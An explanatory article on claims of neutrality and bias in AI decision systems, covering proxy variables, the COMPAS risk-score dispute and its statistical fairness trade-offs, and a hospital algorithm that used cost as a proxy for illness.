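# Bias Awareness and Claims of Neutrality in the Design and Auditing of AI Systems

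## What it means to call an AI system neutral or biased

Employers, courts, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to help decide whom to interview, whom to investigate and whom to treat first. The companies and officials behind these systems often call them neutral, meaning that they favour no group or viewpoint. Critics respond that people chose what the system predicts, which records it uses and which errors are acceptable, and that any of these choices can favour some people over others. Bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of fair or accurate treatment, so an accusation of bias is incomplete without that standard. Bias awareness means designing and checking a system on the assumption that the choices built into it may favour some people, and looking for where they do.

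Suppose a company uses a model to decide which job applicants to interview. The company leaves race, a protected attribute (a trait on which the law forbids discrimination), out of the model's inputs. It includes postcode because past employees from the south of the city, a long bus ride from the office, tended to leave sooner. One hundred people from each of two racial groups apply, and the groups mostly live in different parts of the city. The model recommends 60% of applicants from the north and 20% of those from the south.

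| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from the north | 80 | 30 |
| Northern applicants invited (60%) | 48 | 18 |
| Applicants from the south | 20 | 70 |
| Southern applicants invited (20%) | 4 | 14 |
| Total invited | 52 of 100 | 32 of 100 |

Within each part of the city the two groups do equally well, and changing an applicant's race would not affect the outcome. Yet group A gets 52 interviews and group B gets 32. Postcode is a proxy here, a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. Of the 90 southern applicants, 70 belong to group B, so guessing an applicant's group from a southern postcode would be right more than three-quarters of the time. *Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026) lists postcodes and educational institutions among the inputs through which bias persists after a company deletes race or gender from its hiring data.

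The gap of 20 interviews is not a bias if the standard is equal treatment for equal inputs, but it is if the standard is equal interview rates. If the standard is accuracy, the answer depends on whether southern applicants of both groups really do leave sooner, which the table doesn't show.

### Five grounds for a claim of neutrality

The company could defend its model by saying that it does not use race as an input, an approach researchers call "fairness through unawareness". Two applicants who match on every other input then get the same score, whatever their race. But this does not show how the groups fare overall, and leaving out race can deprive an auditor of the records needed to find out. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, compare deleting race from data to social colour-blindness, the belief that people should not even notice group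 membership. Their example is a system in Los Angeles County that scored homeless people by vulnerability and rated White adults as needier than Black or Latino adults. They argue that deleting race would leave in place everything about the applicants' lives that race had already shaped.

A London medical school's experience decades ago tested several other grounds for calling a system neutral. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes how a staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School wrote a program to do the first screening of applicants. It was meant to save work and remove inconsistencies between human screeners. The programmer studied how staff chose applicants and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the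 initial selection. The national application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and people from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview regardless of their academic record, and as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed out purely because of sex or race.

All of those applicants were judged by the same rule. A fixed rule prevents favours to a colleague's child and keeps a sifter's bad mood from affecting the result. But a rule can be consistent and still lower an applicant's score for being a woman.

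The program also followed the data, in that it closely reproduced the panel's past gradings. This agreement doesn't show whether the record deserves copying or how it came to exist. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, gives the example of a city that installs air-quality sensors. Somebody has to decide which particle sizes to measure, at what height, and whether beside a road or in a park, and the readings depend on those decisions. Rehak also discusses software that forecasts where crime will happen. If its designers counted the money lost as well as the number and type of offences, the predicted hot spots would move to the business and financial districts.

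Rehak fully accepts the claim that software has no motives of its own and that people outside an AI system set its purposes. He concludes that responsibility lies with the organisations that build and deploy the system. The St George's program had no malice, but that did not help the applicants or correct the habits of the panel whose gradings the programmer had copied.

A maker may say that a system takes no political side, a claim now common about chatbots. Unless a test supports it, this claim establishes at most that nobody set out to favour a party. Some advocates extend the claim to policy and expect AI to find solutions free of ideology. Rehak replies that a system can optimise only after someone has defined what counts as better. Hardly anyone disputes that definition for predicting when a machine part will fail, but for ending world hunger, even deciding whether to consider options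 such as cancelling debts or rewriting trade treaties is political.

American discrimination law separates two wrongs that these grounds tend to blur. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes both. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favourably than others in a similar position because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but burdens one group more, without adequate justification. Blindness to the attribute partly answers a charge of disparate treatment, but not one of disparate impact. The place of disparate impact in AI regulation is disputed. A bias audit tests how a system treats groups or viewpoints against a stated measure, and either the maker or an outsider can run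 one.

### Counting errors on 100 people

An audit of a predictive system often begins with a confusion matrix, a table that compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the company hires 100 applicants without looking at the model's scores and waits a year. It has to hire some people the model would have rejected to learn whether they would stay. The model had flagged 24 of the 100 as likely to leave.

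| | Left within a year | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose a model flags 24 of 100 employees as likely to leave, and 20 of the 100 leave. The base rate is the share of people who have the outcome, here 20%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who were wrongly flagged. The model flagged 8 of the 80 employees who stayed, or 10%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, here 8 of 24, or 33%. An employee who plans to stay and wants to know the risk of being wrongly flagged will care about the 10%, while a manager with a list of flagged names should care about the 33%. An auditor calculates these rates for each group and compares them. When base rates differ between groups, the comparisons can conflict, as they did over court risk scores.

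"Left within a year" is the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The company wants good employees, but someone who stays for a decade and does little work counts as a success under this label.

### Choices and values

The example of the same 100 people shows why many critics regard setting an acceptable error as a value judgment. Suppose the company adjusts the model to flag only 12 people, 10 of whom leave. Wrongful flags fall from 8 to 2, and missed leavers rise from 4 to 10. The model makes 12 mistakes under either setting, so the company cannot choose between them by overall accuracy. It has to decide whether turning away a person who would have stayed is worse than hiring a person who leaves.

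Rehak extends the argument to goals and data. A ride-hailing platform needs a model of the car, the driver, the driver's rating and the price. Its designers would probably leave out the driver's happiness, which a trade union would want to include, and the make of the tyres, which a repair shop would want. Every model leaves something out, and what its designers omit depends on their purposes, so Rehak concludes that no data-based system is neutral. Lockwood reaches the same conclusion through the philosophy of interpretation, in particular Hans-Georg Gadamer's view that all understanding starts from prior assumptions. Lockwood proposes that designers bring in more perspectives and keep them open to challenge instead of trying to remove bias.

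The premise seems hard to deny, but the conclusion is less useful than it sounds. If every system is biased, calling a system biased does not distinguish the St George's program from a weather forecast. Somebody still has to check whether a designer's choice hurt a particular group. Rehak does say that weather and astronomical data involve less contested decisions than social data. But the further claim that hidden assumptions "almost certainly benefit the designing actor" is not supported by any count of how often they do.

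A more practical question is where in a system to look. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum offered an answer in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which Ghosh and Wilson credit as the first work to address the subject explicitly. Friedman and Nissenbaum called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, so that neither a random error nor a justified distinction qualifies. They divided such bias by its origin:

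- Pre-existing bias comes from society or an institution and enters with the design. St George's is an example. So is a program that encoded the British Nationality Act of 1981, including its rule that a man was the father only of his legitimate children while a woman was the mother of all of hers.
- Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools or from the way designers turn a task into code. If a booking screen has room for only a few flights, the sorting method can decide which airline sells the seat.
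- Emergent bias appears in use, when the users or the circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind, as when a clinic applies to children a model fitted to adults.

An auditor can look for pre-existing bias in the records and for technical bias in the design, but a test before launch may miss emergent bias because the mismatch that causes it has not happened yet.

### The case for some bias, and for written rules

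Another reply to the critics accepts that every system is biased but denies that this is always a fault. *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) follows the philosopher Thomas Kelly in defining bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". A biased coin breaks the symmetry between heads and tails, but this is not a moral fault. Since the world is asymmetrical, a perfectly symmetrical model would describe it badly, and any method of drawing conclusions from limited data has to favour some patterns over others. Ghosh and Wilson, whose views are otherwise close to the critics', give the example of a model that offers flu jabs to older adults and young children first. The model has an age bias, but an age-blind queue would be unfair to the people at greatest risk.

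Waters and Honenberger hold that a bias is unacceptable when it makes the system misrepresent something, distributes resources unfairly, or breaks a valid standard of procedure. Whether a bias is acceptable also depends on the purpose. American loan records from 1931 to 2023 reflect decades of discrimination against non-white and female borrowers. A historian can accept that asymmetry as an accurate picture of the past, while a bank that uses the records to predict who will repay next year may be treating people unfairly. Waters and Honenberger acknowledge that the scheme is not a mechanical test, and two reasonable people could apply it to the same system and disagree. But it requires anyone alleging bias to say which symmetry the system broke and why that matters. Schwartz and colleagues likewise hold that some bias in AI is purposeful and beneficial, and that zero risk of bias is unattainable.

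Defenders of automation can also argue that a written rule is easier to inspect than a human mind. The St George's case partly supports them. According to the editorial in the AI Incident Database, the program introduced no new bias and merely reflected what the staff were already doing. People had only suspected discrimination by the selection panel, but the program gave two senior lecturers something definite to report to the Commission for Racial Equality. They did so only in December 1986, more than four years after the program had taken over the initial selection. Many staff did not know what it contained, and those who knew had not reported it. Current models that learn from data often have no readable line containing such a deduction, but an auditor can still test them on thousands of altered applications, which would be impossible with a human panel.

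One of the commission's proposed remedies was the opposite of blindness. It wanted the national form to ask about racial origin, because the share of minority students at a school means little unless one knows their share among applicants. Schwartz and colleagues warn, however, that human biases are mostly implicit and that knowing about them does not bring them under control.

### What researchers mean by bias, and what the public assumes

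Researchers who study bias in AI often don't say which sense of the word they mean. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on biases tied to human identity, drawn from ten years of work at four leading venues for research on AI, language technology and fairness, and found no working definition of bias in 155 of them, or 82%. Sixty-one of the 155 offered only examples, such as a translation system that wrongly assumes a doctor is male. The other 94 gave only a mathematical measure, such as the difference between the numbers of men and women in a set of images. Counting those 94 as lacking a definition is a little harsh, since a formula does set a standard, even if it doesn't show why departing from that standard wrongs anyone. The review also found the research narrow, with 151 papers dealing with gender, often because datasets with gender labels were easy to get, and only 20 including advice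 on using their findings in real systems.

Several experiments suggest that people outside the research community tend to assume that machines are impartial. In the seven studies reported in *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination*, Jago and Laurin (2022) found evidence that people expect less discrimination from algorithms because they think algorithms are more accurate and less emotional. In another seven studies, with 1,757 participants, Li and colleagues found that people saw less discrimination in an AI decision than in an identical human one. Li and colleagues attributed this to inferred intention, since participants viewed the AI as neutral and the human as selfish or malicious. These participants were relying on the "no motives" ground, treating the absence of a motive as evidence about the outcome.

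Chao and Choi (2026) found a similar pattern in six experiments with more than 2,500 people, who imagined a workplace dispute over a bonus or promotion. Participants thought a favorable decision was fair whether a person or an AI made it, but they thought an unfavorable one was fairer, and were more willing to accept it, when it came from an AI. This difference disappeared when the researchers reminded them that algorithms often replicate human biases. People who have actually lost a promotion may be less accepting than those who only imagined it.

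Other evidence is mixed. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* describes an online experiment by researchers at the University of Portsmouth and the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, in which participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker but then rated its decisions as less fair. Opinion also shifts with the comparison people have in mind. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports a survey by Florian Stoeckel and colleagues of 11,000 people in eight European countries about discrimination in public-sector hiring. Half rated AI first and half rated human recruiters first. Those who rated human recruiters first gave AI better ratings, although the question about AI was the same for everyone.

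## Court risk scores: two audits of COMPAS that reached opposite verdicts

COMPAS is a commercial tool that courts across the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. Northpointe, which made COMPAS and now trades as equivant, replied that it was not. The two sides agreed on most of the numbers but disagreed about which ones measured bias.

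### What the score predicts and how courts use it

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Most people who enter the Broward County jail answer a questionnaire, and the software produces scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Defendants awaiting trial get one score for reoffending in general, one for violence and one for failing to appear in court. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the general score as a prediction of a new misdemeanour or felony within two years.

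The questions cover prior arrests, crime among friends and family, work, housing, drug use and personality. The philosopher Brian Hedden points out in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that they do not cover race, so COMPAS is blind to race in the same way as the hiring model that sorted applicants by postcode. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the news story that accompanied the audit, put the number of questions at 137. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected to researchers treating all 137 as inputs, saying that most record a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. Northpointe told ProPublica that its exact calculations were proprietary, so outsiders had to test the tool by comparing its scores with what defendants went on to do.

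ProPublica reports that courts consult risk scores at every stage of a case, starting when they set a defendant's bond. Broward County uses COMPAS mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. The judge sees the score but makes the decision.

### ProPublica's audit of Broward County

According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to criminal records up to April 2016. They then checked 400 random cases and found errors in just under 4%.

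The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances and arrests for missing a court hearing. They calculated error rates for the 7,214 people with enough follow-up, treating any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The table gives their results for the two largest racial groups.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
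|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. The opposite error, a low score for someone who went on to reoffend, was much more common among white defendants. The gap in false positives remained when ProPublica raised the cut-off to count only scores of 8 or more, with rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The violence score had a similar gap and predicted poorly overall, since only one in five of the people it flagged had a new arrest for a violent crime.

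The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used ProPublica's data to test whether longer criminal records or more serious charges explained the difference. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), she found that the difference persisted among people with few prior offences and among people charged only with misdemeanours. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and type of charge.

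### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe argued that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. A judge sees only the score and doesn't know who will reoffend, so the company looked at how often the people the tool had flagged went on to reoffend. Flagged defendants of both races did so at about the same rate (last row of the table), and the small remaining difference was in the opposite direction from the one ProPublica had criticized. Researchers call equal reoffending rates among flagged defendants predictive parity.

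The criminologist Anthony Flores and colleagues defended COMPAS with a related test called calibration. A score is calibrated between groups if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of group, so a 7 means the same risk for a Black defendant as for a white one. Without calibration, a judge would have a reason to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and had predictive parity at the disputed cut-offs.

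The same COMPAS score corresponded to a lower risk of reoffending for women than for men. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, found that women in Broward County with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with a 7 reoffended more than 60% of the time. A woman with a 7 was about as risky as a man with a 5. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. The scores were inaccurate because they ignored sex, a protected attribute, and a judge who relied on them without adjustment would have jailed some women while releasing riskier men. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court approved this in *State v. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that it makes the predictions more accurate.

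### Why both sides could be right

Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 500 will reoffend, and in group B, 300 will. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged and do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
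| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 120 of 700 = 17% |

In both groups, 60% of flagged people reoffend, which is the kind of equality Northpointe wanted. Yet people in group A who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as such people in the other group. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more of its members, and because 40% of flags are wrong in either group, it also makes more mistakes in group A. Those mistakes fall on a smaller number of people who will not reoffend.

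Chouldechova expressed this as an identity, an equation that holds for any tool and any group. It links the base rate (*p*) and the false positive rate (FPR) to two other quantities:

- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. It equals one minus the false discovery rate.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.

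The share of the whole group who reoffend and have a flag is *p* × (1 − FNR). For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV flagged people who do not reoffend, which at a PPV of 60% means two for every three. Multiplying these two quantities gives the wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the share who do not reoffend, turns that into the false positive rate:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

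For group A, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40%. For group B, the first term drops to 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, so the rate is 17%. If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, they cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates, unless the tool makes no false positives. The Broward figures fit the identity. Using the white base rate of 39% in the calculation for Black defendants, and changing nothing else, lowers their false positive rate from 45% to 27%, most of the way to the white rate of 23%.

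The identity also helps explain the effect of a mistake in ProPublica's dataset. Among people whom the county had assessed too late for two full years of follow-up, the reporters kept those who had reoffended and dropped those who had not. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly changed, because each is calculated from people with only one of the two outcomes. The PPV, however, depends on the mix of outcomes. If the error rates stay at their original values, correcting the reoffending rate lowers the PPV from 61% to about 52% for all defendants together, which means that nearly half the people with a medium or high score had no new arrest within two years. The mistake therefore had little effect on ProPublica's main finding, but it made a medium or high score look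 more reliable than it was.

### A theorem for any method of scoring

The identity concerns a yes-or-no flag. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores that work as probabilities. They considered three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. A method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly.

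A short calculation shows why. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate, *p*. If the group's reoffenders have an average score of *x* and everyone else in it has an average score of *y*, then *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*. If two groups have the same *x* and *y* but different values of *p*, the equation can hold for both only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. Every reoffender then has a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

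Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. When base rates are equal, a tool can meet the conditions, for example by giving everyone the same score, but a useful tool may still not meet them. The theorem applies to human judgment as well as software, so a judge who estimates risk by instinct faces the same conflict. So does a city that scores welfare claimants for fraud, as Amsterdam found.

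Some scholars took these results to mean that neutrality between races is unattainable. That follows only if fairness requires satisfying all of the conflicting measures, and the debate since then has been about whether it does.

### Choosing a measure by its consequences

One way to choose is to consider what a court does with the flag. Suppose it adds ten months to the sentence of every flagged defendant. By Chouldechova's reasoning, people who would not have reoffended then serve extra time in proportion to their false positive rate. In Broward County that would be an average of 4.5 months for Black defendants and 2.3 months for white ones, even if the scores were calibrated. If a flag brings a place on a drug programme instead, a wrongful flag does much less harm, and missing a reoffender may matter more. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and 15 or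 more times as serious as a wrongful flag.

Chouldechova also calculated that if the PPV for Black defendants had to match the white figure of 59%, lowering their false positive rate to the white level would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. Letting the PPVs differ would reduce accuracy far less, and she thinks this may be better in some cases. A court could close the gap this way by setting a different cut-off for each race, but that would classify defendants by race, and American courts are suspicious of any government that does so.

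Corbett-Davies and Goel also judge a rule by its consequences, but they oppose equal error rates. They favour one risk threshold for everybody, set by comparing the harm of detaining a person with the benefit of preventing a crime. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the threshold is a 25% risk. They calculated from estimates of violent reoffending in Broward County that equalising false positive rates would require thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white ones. (They print the two figures in reverse, but their explanation that white defendants would face the stricter rule fits only this order.) Courts would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 28% risk. Since most violent criminals know their victims, the extra crime would fall largely on Black neighbourhoods.

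Corbett-Davies and Goel add that a false positive rate can fall without anyone being better off. Suppose the police start arresting more members of group A for minor drug offences, adding 300 people whom the tool does not flag and who do not reoffend. The false positive rate falls from 40% (200 out of 500) to 25% (200 out of 800), even though the only change is 300 needless arrests. They also equalised the Broward rates by deliberately making the predictions for Black defendants less accurate, until those predictions were barely better than chance.

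This is a persuasive case against writing equal error rates into law, as a failed 2019 Idaho bill would have done for pretrial tools. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) cite the bill in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, an expanded version of the 2018 paper, as a sign of how far such formal measures had spread beyond universities. They recommend treating the design of an algorithm as a policy choice and arguing openly about the trade-offs.

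The argument for a single threshold is a weaker defence of COMPAS itself. A single threshold is fair only if the court has good estimates of individual risk. In ProPublica's test, COMPAS correctly ranked a defendant who reoffended against one who did not about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single threshold also assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm and so justify a different threshold.

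They also don't think calibration is enough. In their example, a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants ignores income and credit history and scores people only by postcode. If Black and white residents of the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated and would pass Northpointe's test, but the bank can still refuse nearly all its creditworthy Black applicants because they live in riskier areas.

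### Hedden's coins

Hedden asks whether any of these statistics is a requirement of fairness. He imagines giving each person a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and randomly assigning people to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Hedden considers this algorithm perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant fact and predicts as accurately as possible.

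Room A has 12 people whose coins have a 75% chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 12.5% chance. Room B has 10 people with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict, each room gets ten heads, so the base rates are equal. The error rates are not:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
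| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50/50. Hedden tests his algorithm against eleven proposed statistical criteria of fairness, and it meets only calibration within groups. The ten it violates include predictive parity, which Northpointe relied on, and the error-rate measures ProPublica used. He concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness, since a fair algorithm can violate any of them.

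One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is necessary, and this one seems to require only that the reader accept that the coin algorithm is fair. Hedden acknowledges limits to the comparison, since race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression and affects the arrests, jobs and housing on which a tool bases its predictions. He also accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness and that a calibrated algorithm may still be unfair for other reasons.

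*People are not coins*, a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, objects to the comparison and argues that predictions like those of COMPAS may have to meet standards that the coin algorithm does not. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas COMPAS scores a defendant by what happened to other people who gave similar answers. This seems a fair objection to applying Hedden's conclusion directly to courts. His example still rules out the simplest form of ProPublica's argument, that unequal error rates alone show the tool is biased.

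Hedden also separates a prediction from what people do with it. If an accurate score leads to an unjust result, the remedy may be to change the bail rules or the social conditions behind the different base rates, rather than the algorithm.

### Arrests as a record of crime

Both audits treated a new arrest as proof of reoffending and the lack of one as proof of good behaviour, but arrests are an imperfect record of crime. Chouldechova quotes FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many of the people the audits counted as non-reoffenders may have reoffended without being caught.

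Missed crimes would matter less if the police missed them equally in every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Black and white people who commit the same offence often face different chances of arrest, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000, if 200 of the 700 supposed non-reoffenders in group B had committed undetected crimes, the true base rates would be equal, at 50%. If some of those 200 had been flagged, a flag would mean the same risk of arrest in both groups but a higher risk of crime in group B, so the tool would pass Northpointe's test on arrest records but fail it on actual behaviour. ProPublica's false positive rates would also be unreliable, since some of the "false" positives would be true ones. A similar gap between label and reality caused trouble in a hospital programme that used cost as a proxy for illness.

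Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violence, which researchers think are less distorted. In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. They take this as a sign that the groups really did differ, but acknowledge that arrest rates are approximations and that past discrimination contributed to the difference. More arrest data cannot show how much of the gap comes from policing, because the police produce every arrest record.

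### Comparing the scores with judges

A court that drops a risk score relies on the judge's own estimate instead, so the tool's errors need to be compared with human ones. The best-known comparison examined bail decisions using a purpose-built machine-learning model, not COMPAS. In one simulation, letting the model choose whom to jail reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The researchers found that such gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

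These results come from a simulation, and nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. The researchers dealt with this partly by using the fact that cases are assigned to judges almost at random and some judges are more lenient than others. Judges may also have aims that the model does not include, such as preventing violent crime in particular.

Studies of people who are not judges suggest the same, though less dramatically. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that members of the public predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated their experiment and got nearly the same result, but found that algorithms did better than people in three other datasets. The algorithms' lead was especially large when participants did not get immediate feedback on each prediction,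 and judges rarely get such feedback.

Even an accurate score can have unexpected effects once a judge reads it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read accounts of defendants, some with a risk estimate attached. With the estimate, the probability of incarceration fell from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and rose from 45.8% to 61.2% for poor ones, a reversal that an audit of the score alone would have missed.

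In American bail hearings, judges often receive an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain, and they frequently override it. The bail study's simulated gains therefore depend on how often, and in which cases, judges follow the advice. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes". He would instead examine the institution that uses the algorithm. For a court, that would mean comparing whom judges jailed, and for how long, before and after the court adopted the score.

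## A hospital programme that used cost to stand for illness

American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes that give some patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software that scores patients to identify those who need the help most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software did not use race, and it predicted health care costs, as it was designed to do, about equally well for both groups.

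The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. The industry estimates that hospitals and insurers use such tools on roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

### From insurance claims to extra care

ProPublica's reporters could only compare COMPAS scores with later arrests. Obermeyer and colleagues also had the algorithm's inputs and knew what it was trained to predict, so they could trace a gap to its cause. The inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The algorithm used them to predict the cost of the patient's care in the following year.

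The hospital in the study ranked its patients by this prediction. It automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it sent the primary care doctor information about the case and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

There were good reasons to predict cost. Insurance records have no entry for how much care a person will need, but they list every payment, and sicker people generally receive more treatment. Hospitals also hoped the programme would save money. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost.

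### Comparing patients with the same score

The researchers studied 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, using the race that patients had reported to the hospital. Black patients had 1.9 active chronic illnesses on average, compared with 1.2 for white patients. Yet the algorithm gave the two groups similar risk scores, with the average Black patient at the 52nd percentile and the average white patient at the 50th. This suggests that the scores understated how ill Black patients were relative to white patients.

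A better test was whether patients with the same score were equally ill. This is the calibration test from the COMPAS dispute, with illness in place of a new arrest. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Using earlier research, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the difference in diabetes alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

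The researchers then ran the same test on cost, and the gap almost disappeared. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm was therefore well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness, so Black and white patients who were equally ill must have had different costs.

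Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients, and they still cost $1,144 less when the researchers compared people with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including transport, the difficulty of leaving work or children, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, in which those with a Black doctor accepted more of the preventive care offered. The audit does not show how much each cause contributes, but any of them would make cost a misleading label for illness.

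### Two patients with four illnesses each

Suppose patient A is white, patient B is Black, and each has four equally serious chronic illnesses. Patient A lives near the hospital and sees a specialist about each illness, and this care costs $2,500 per illness, or $10,000 a year. Patient B lives further away and loses pay for every appointment, so goes less often, and this care costs $2,000 per illness, or $8,000 a year. The algorithm predicts both totals exactly from last year's bills.

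If the hospital offers a place to anyone with a predicted cost above $9,000, patient A gets one and patient B doesn't. Patient B would need a fifth illness to reach patient A's score. Both predictions are perfect, so there is no bias by the standard of accurate cost prediction, although there is by the standard of need. A more accurate model would not help patient B because, as Obermeyer and colleagues write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

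The algorithm can produce this result without data on anyone's race, because patient B's bills are already lower. Adding race to the inputs would probably have changed the predictions little, because at any given score the two groups in the study went on to cost about the same.

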